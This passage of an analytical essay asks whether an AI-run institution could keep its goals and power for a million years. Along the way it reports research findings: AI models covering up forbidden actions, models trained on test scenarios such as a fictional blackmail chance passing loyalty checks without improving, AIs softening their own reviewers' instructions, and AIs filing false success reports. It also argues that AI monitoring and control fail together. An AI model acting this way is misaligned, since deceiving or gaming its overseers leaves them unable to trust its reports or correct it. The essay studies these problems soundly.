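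Goals can also drift as a system learns. People's values seem to be a tangle of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if AIs' values are too, learning a new fact could alter a goal. The proposed safeguards are to reset AIs often to a state that the institution has tested, and to have less experienced copies supervise those that must work for long periods. But a reset also erases what the AI has learned. In March's simulation of a changing world, an organisation whose beliefs stayed fixed ended up with beliefs no more accurate than guesses. An institution would have to update its AIs' knowledge without changing their goals, and Finnveden and colleagues are not sure that knowledge and goals can be cleanly separated.

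An institution that faced one potentially fatal decision a day would have an even chance of lasting a million years only if its chance of getting each one wrong were about two in a billion or less. Confirming such a low error rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 1.6 billion tests without a failure. Developers could run that many tests on software, but only in situations that somebody has thought to simulate.

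AI developers in 2026 are nowhere near this. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which describes Anthropic's work on what happens inside AI models, that Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey also warns that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, so efforts to shape Claude's character may change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

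OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports the same weakness. Researchers gave a partly trained model documents that set either a good or a bad example. The bad examples made it behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference. This suggests that lock-in would be difficult, because an institution's AIs would have to keep their goals through a great deal of later learning.

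*AI safety at the frontier* describes a related problem. Training a model on scenarios like those in a test, such as a fictional chance to blackmail an engineer, improves its behaviour in the test but not in separate audits. Such a model would pass an institution's loyalty checks without being any more loyal. Improvements seem to carry over better to other situations when developers teach models the reasons for good behaviour.

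More encouragingly, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train away ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained for, in long simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. So training can produce improvements that carry over, at least for faults that researchers already know how to measure, but an institution that has to keep the same goal for a million years will also develop faults that nobody has measured.

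Supervision by other AIs has its own problems. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AIs that set up their own reviewers sometimes give them instructions that lead to softer reviews. Some AIs also write reports that convince a reviewer they have succeeded when they have not, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact form of cheating. Adding different kinds of safeguard may help less than hoped. *Returning to ARC* argues that methods for monitoring and controlling AI will probably stop working at around the same point, when people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if somebody points it out.

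These results come from companies working quickly on systems they hope to sell, while Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution with no competitors and plenty of time, so their middle step may still prove possible. But they wrote that solving alignment was likely "given enough time and investment", and three years of heavy investment have not yet produced an AI whose goals anyone could safely make permanent.

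### Holding on to power

The last step, preventing disruption, assumes the institution already dominates the world's economy and armed forces. Natural disasters would be a small threat to it. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying civilisation this century. That is about one in a million a year, which is slightly too high for an even chance of lasting a million years. But the main global danger from asteroids and volcanoes is dust that blocks the sun and kills crops, and AIs with nuclear power or large stores of energy would not need crops.

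The institution could deal with human opponents by watching them. In 2022, eight chips that together did at least roughly as much computing as a human brain rented for $10 an hour. Using eight such chips to watch each of the world's eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's total output. If computing became 100 times cheaper, this would cost $7 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues cite past price falls of between sixfold and 300-fold per decade, and at those rates a 100-fold fall would take between eight and 26 years. They think far less surveillance would be enough, as long as it stopped anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving to found a rival civilisation in space. They are least sure about computer security, because in a highly centralised world a single successful hack could do damage everywhere.

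The argument is weakest where the institution does not dominate. Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"* suggests that technology could greatly reduce most sources of instability, including death, chaos and natural events, but is less likely to remove competition between societies. Governments run by digital minds could still attack or threaten one another. Competition might end anyway if the first developer of very advanced AI gained a lead worth centuries of progress, if the major powers agreed to divide up space, or if territory in space turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

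Until then, competition also undermines the remedies for drift. An institution that feared losing its values could freeze its technology and reset its AIs every week, but only if no rival was still learning. Otherwise, it would have to keep adopting new systems it had not fully tested. The totalitarian states Caplan describes faced much the same choice when they let future leaders study freer countries.

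This is why Caplan saw movement towards world government as the main political danger. On Econlib in 2008, he gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He called the figure a guess, and he made it long before AI could do most office work.

### What lasting for ever would require

An institution that survives for a million years has still not survived indefinitely. Indefinite survival requires, as it does for any organisation, a hazard whose total over all future years, H, is finite. The chance that the institution never ends is then

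exp(−H).

Even a hazard that falls towards zero may not fall fast enough for an institution to last indefinitely. Suppose the hazard is 0.5 per cent a year in the first century, half that in the second, a third of the original rate in the third, and so on. Only about 2 per cent of such institutions would be left after 100,000 years, and eventually none would, because the cumulative hazard grows without limit.

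Finnveden and colleagues describe how the hazard might fall like this. An institution could make itself safe for a few decades, use that time to make itself safe for a few centuries, and continue from there, so it would not have to be perfectly stable at the start. This is a form of self-improvement, and it raises the same question of whether each gain makes the next one easier or harder to find.

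They and Karnofsky also argue that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society that has not locked itself in could still do so in any later year, while one that has will stay locked in. If the chance of lock-in is 1 per cent a century, 63 per cent of societies will be locked in after 10,000 years. But this assumes that lock-in is permanent. If locked-in societies also had a 1 per cent chance of escaping each century, only half of all societies would be locked in over the long run.

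No institution can keep lowering its hazard for ever, because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy. A stronger alien civilisation might end it sooner, though probably not for billions of years. Finnveden and colleagues still put the chance that a trillion-year society is feasible at 20 per cent or more. Such a society would need an average hazard of no more than about 7 in 10 trillion a year to have an even chance of lasting that long.
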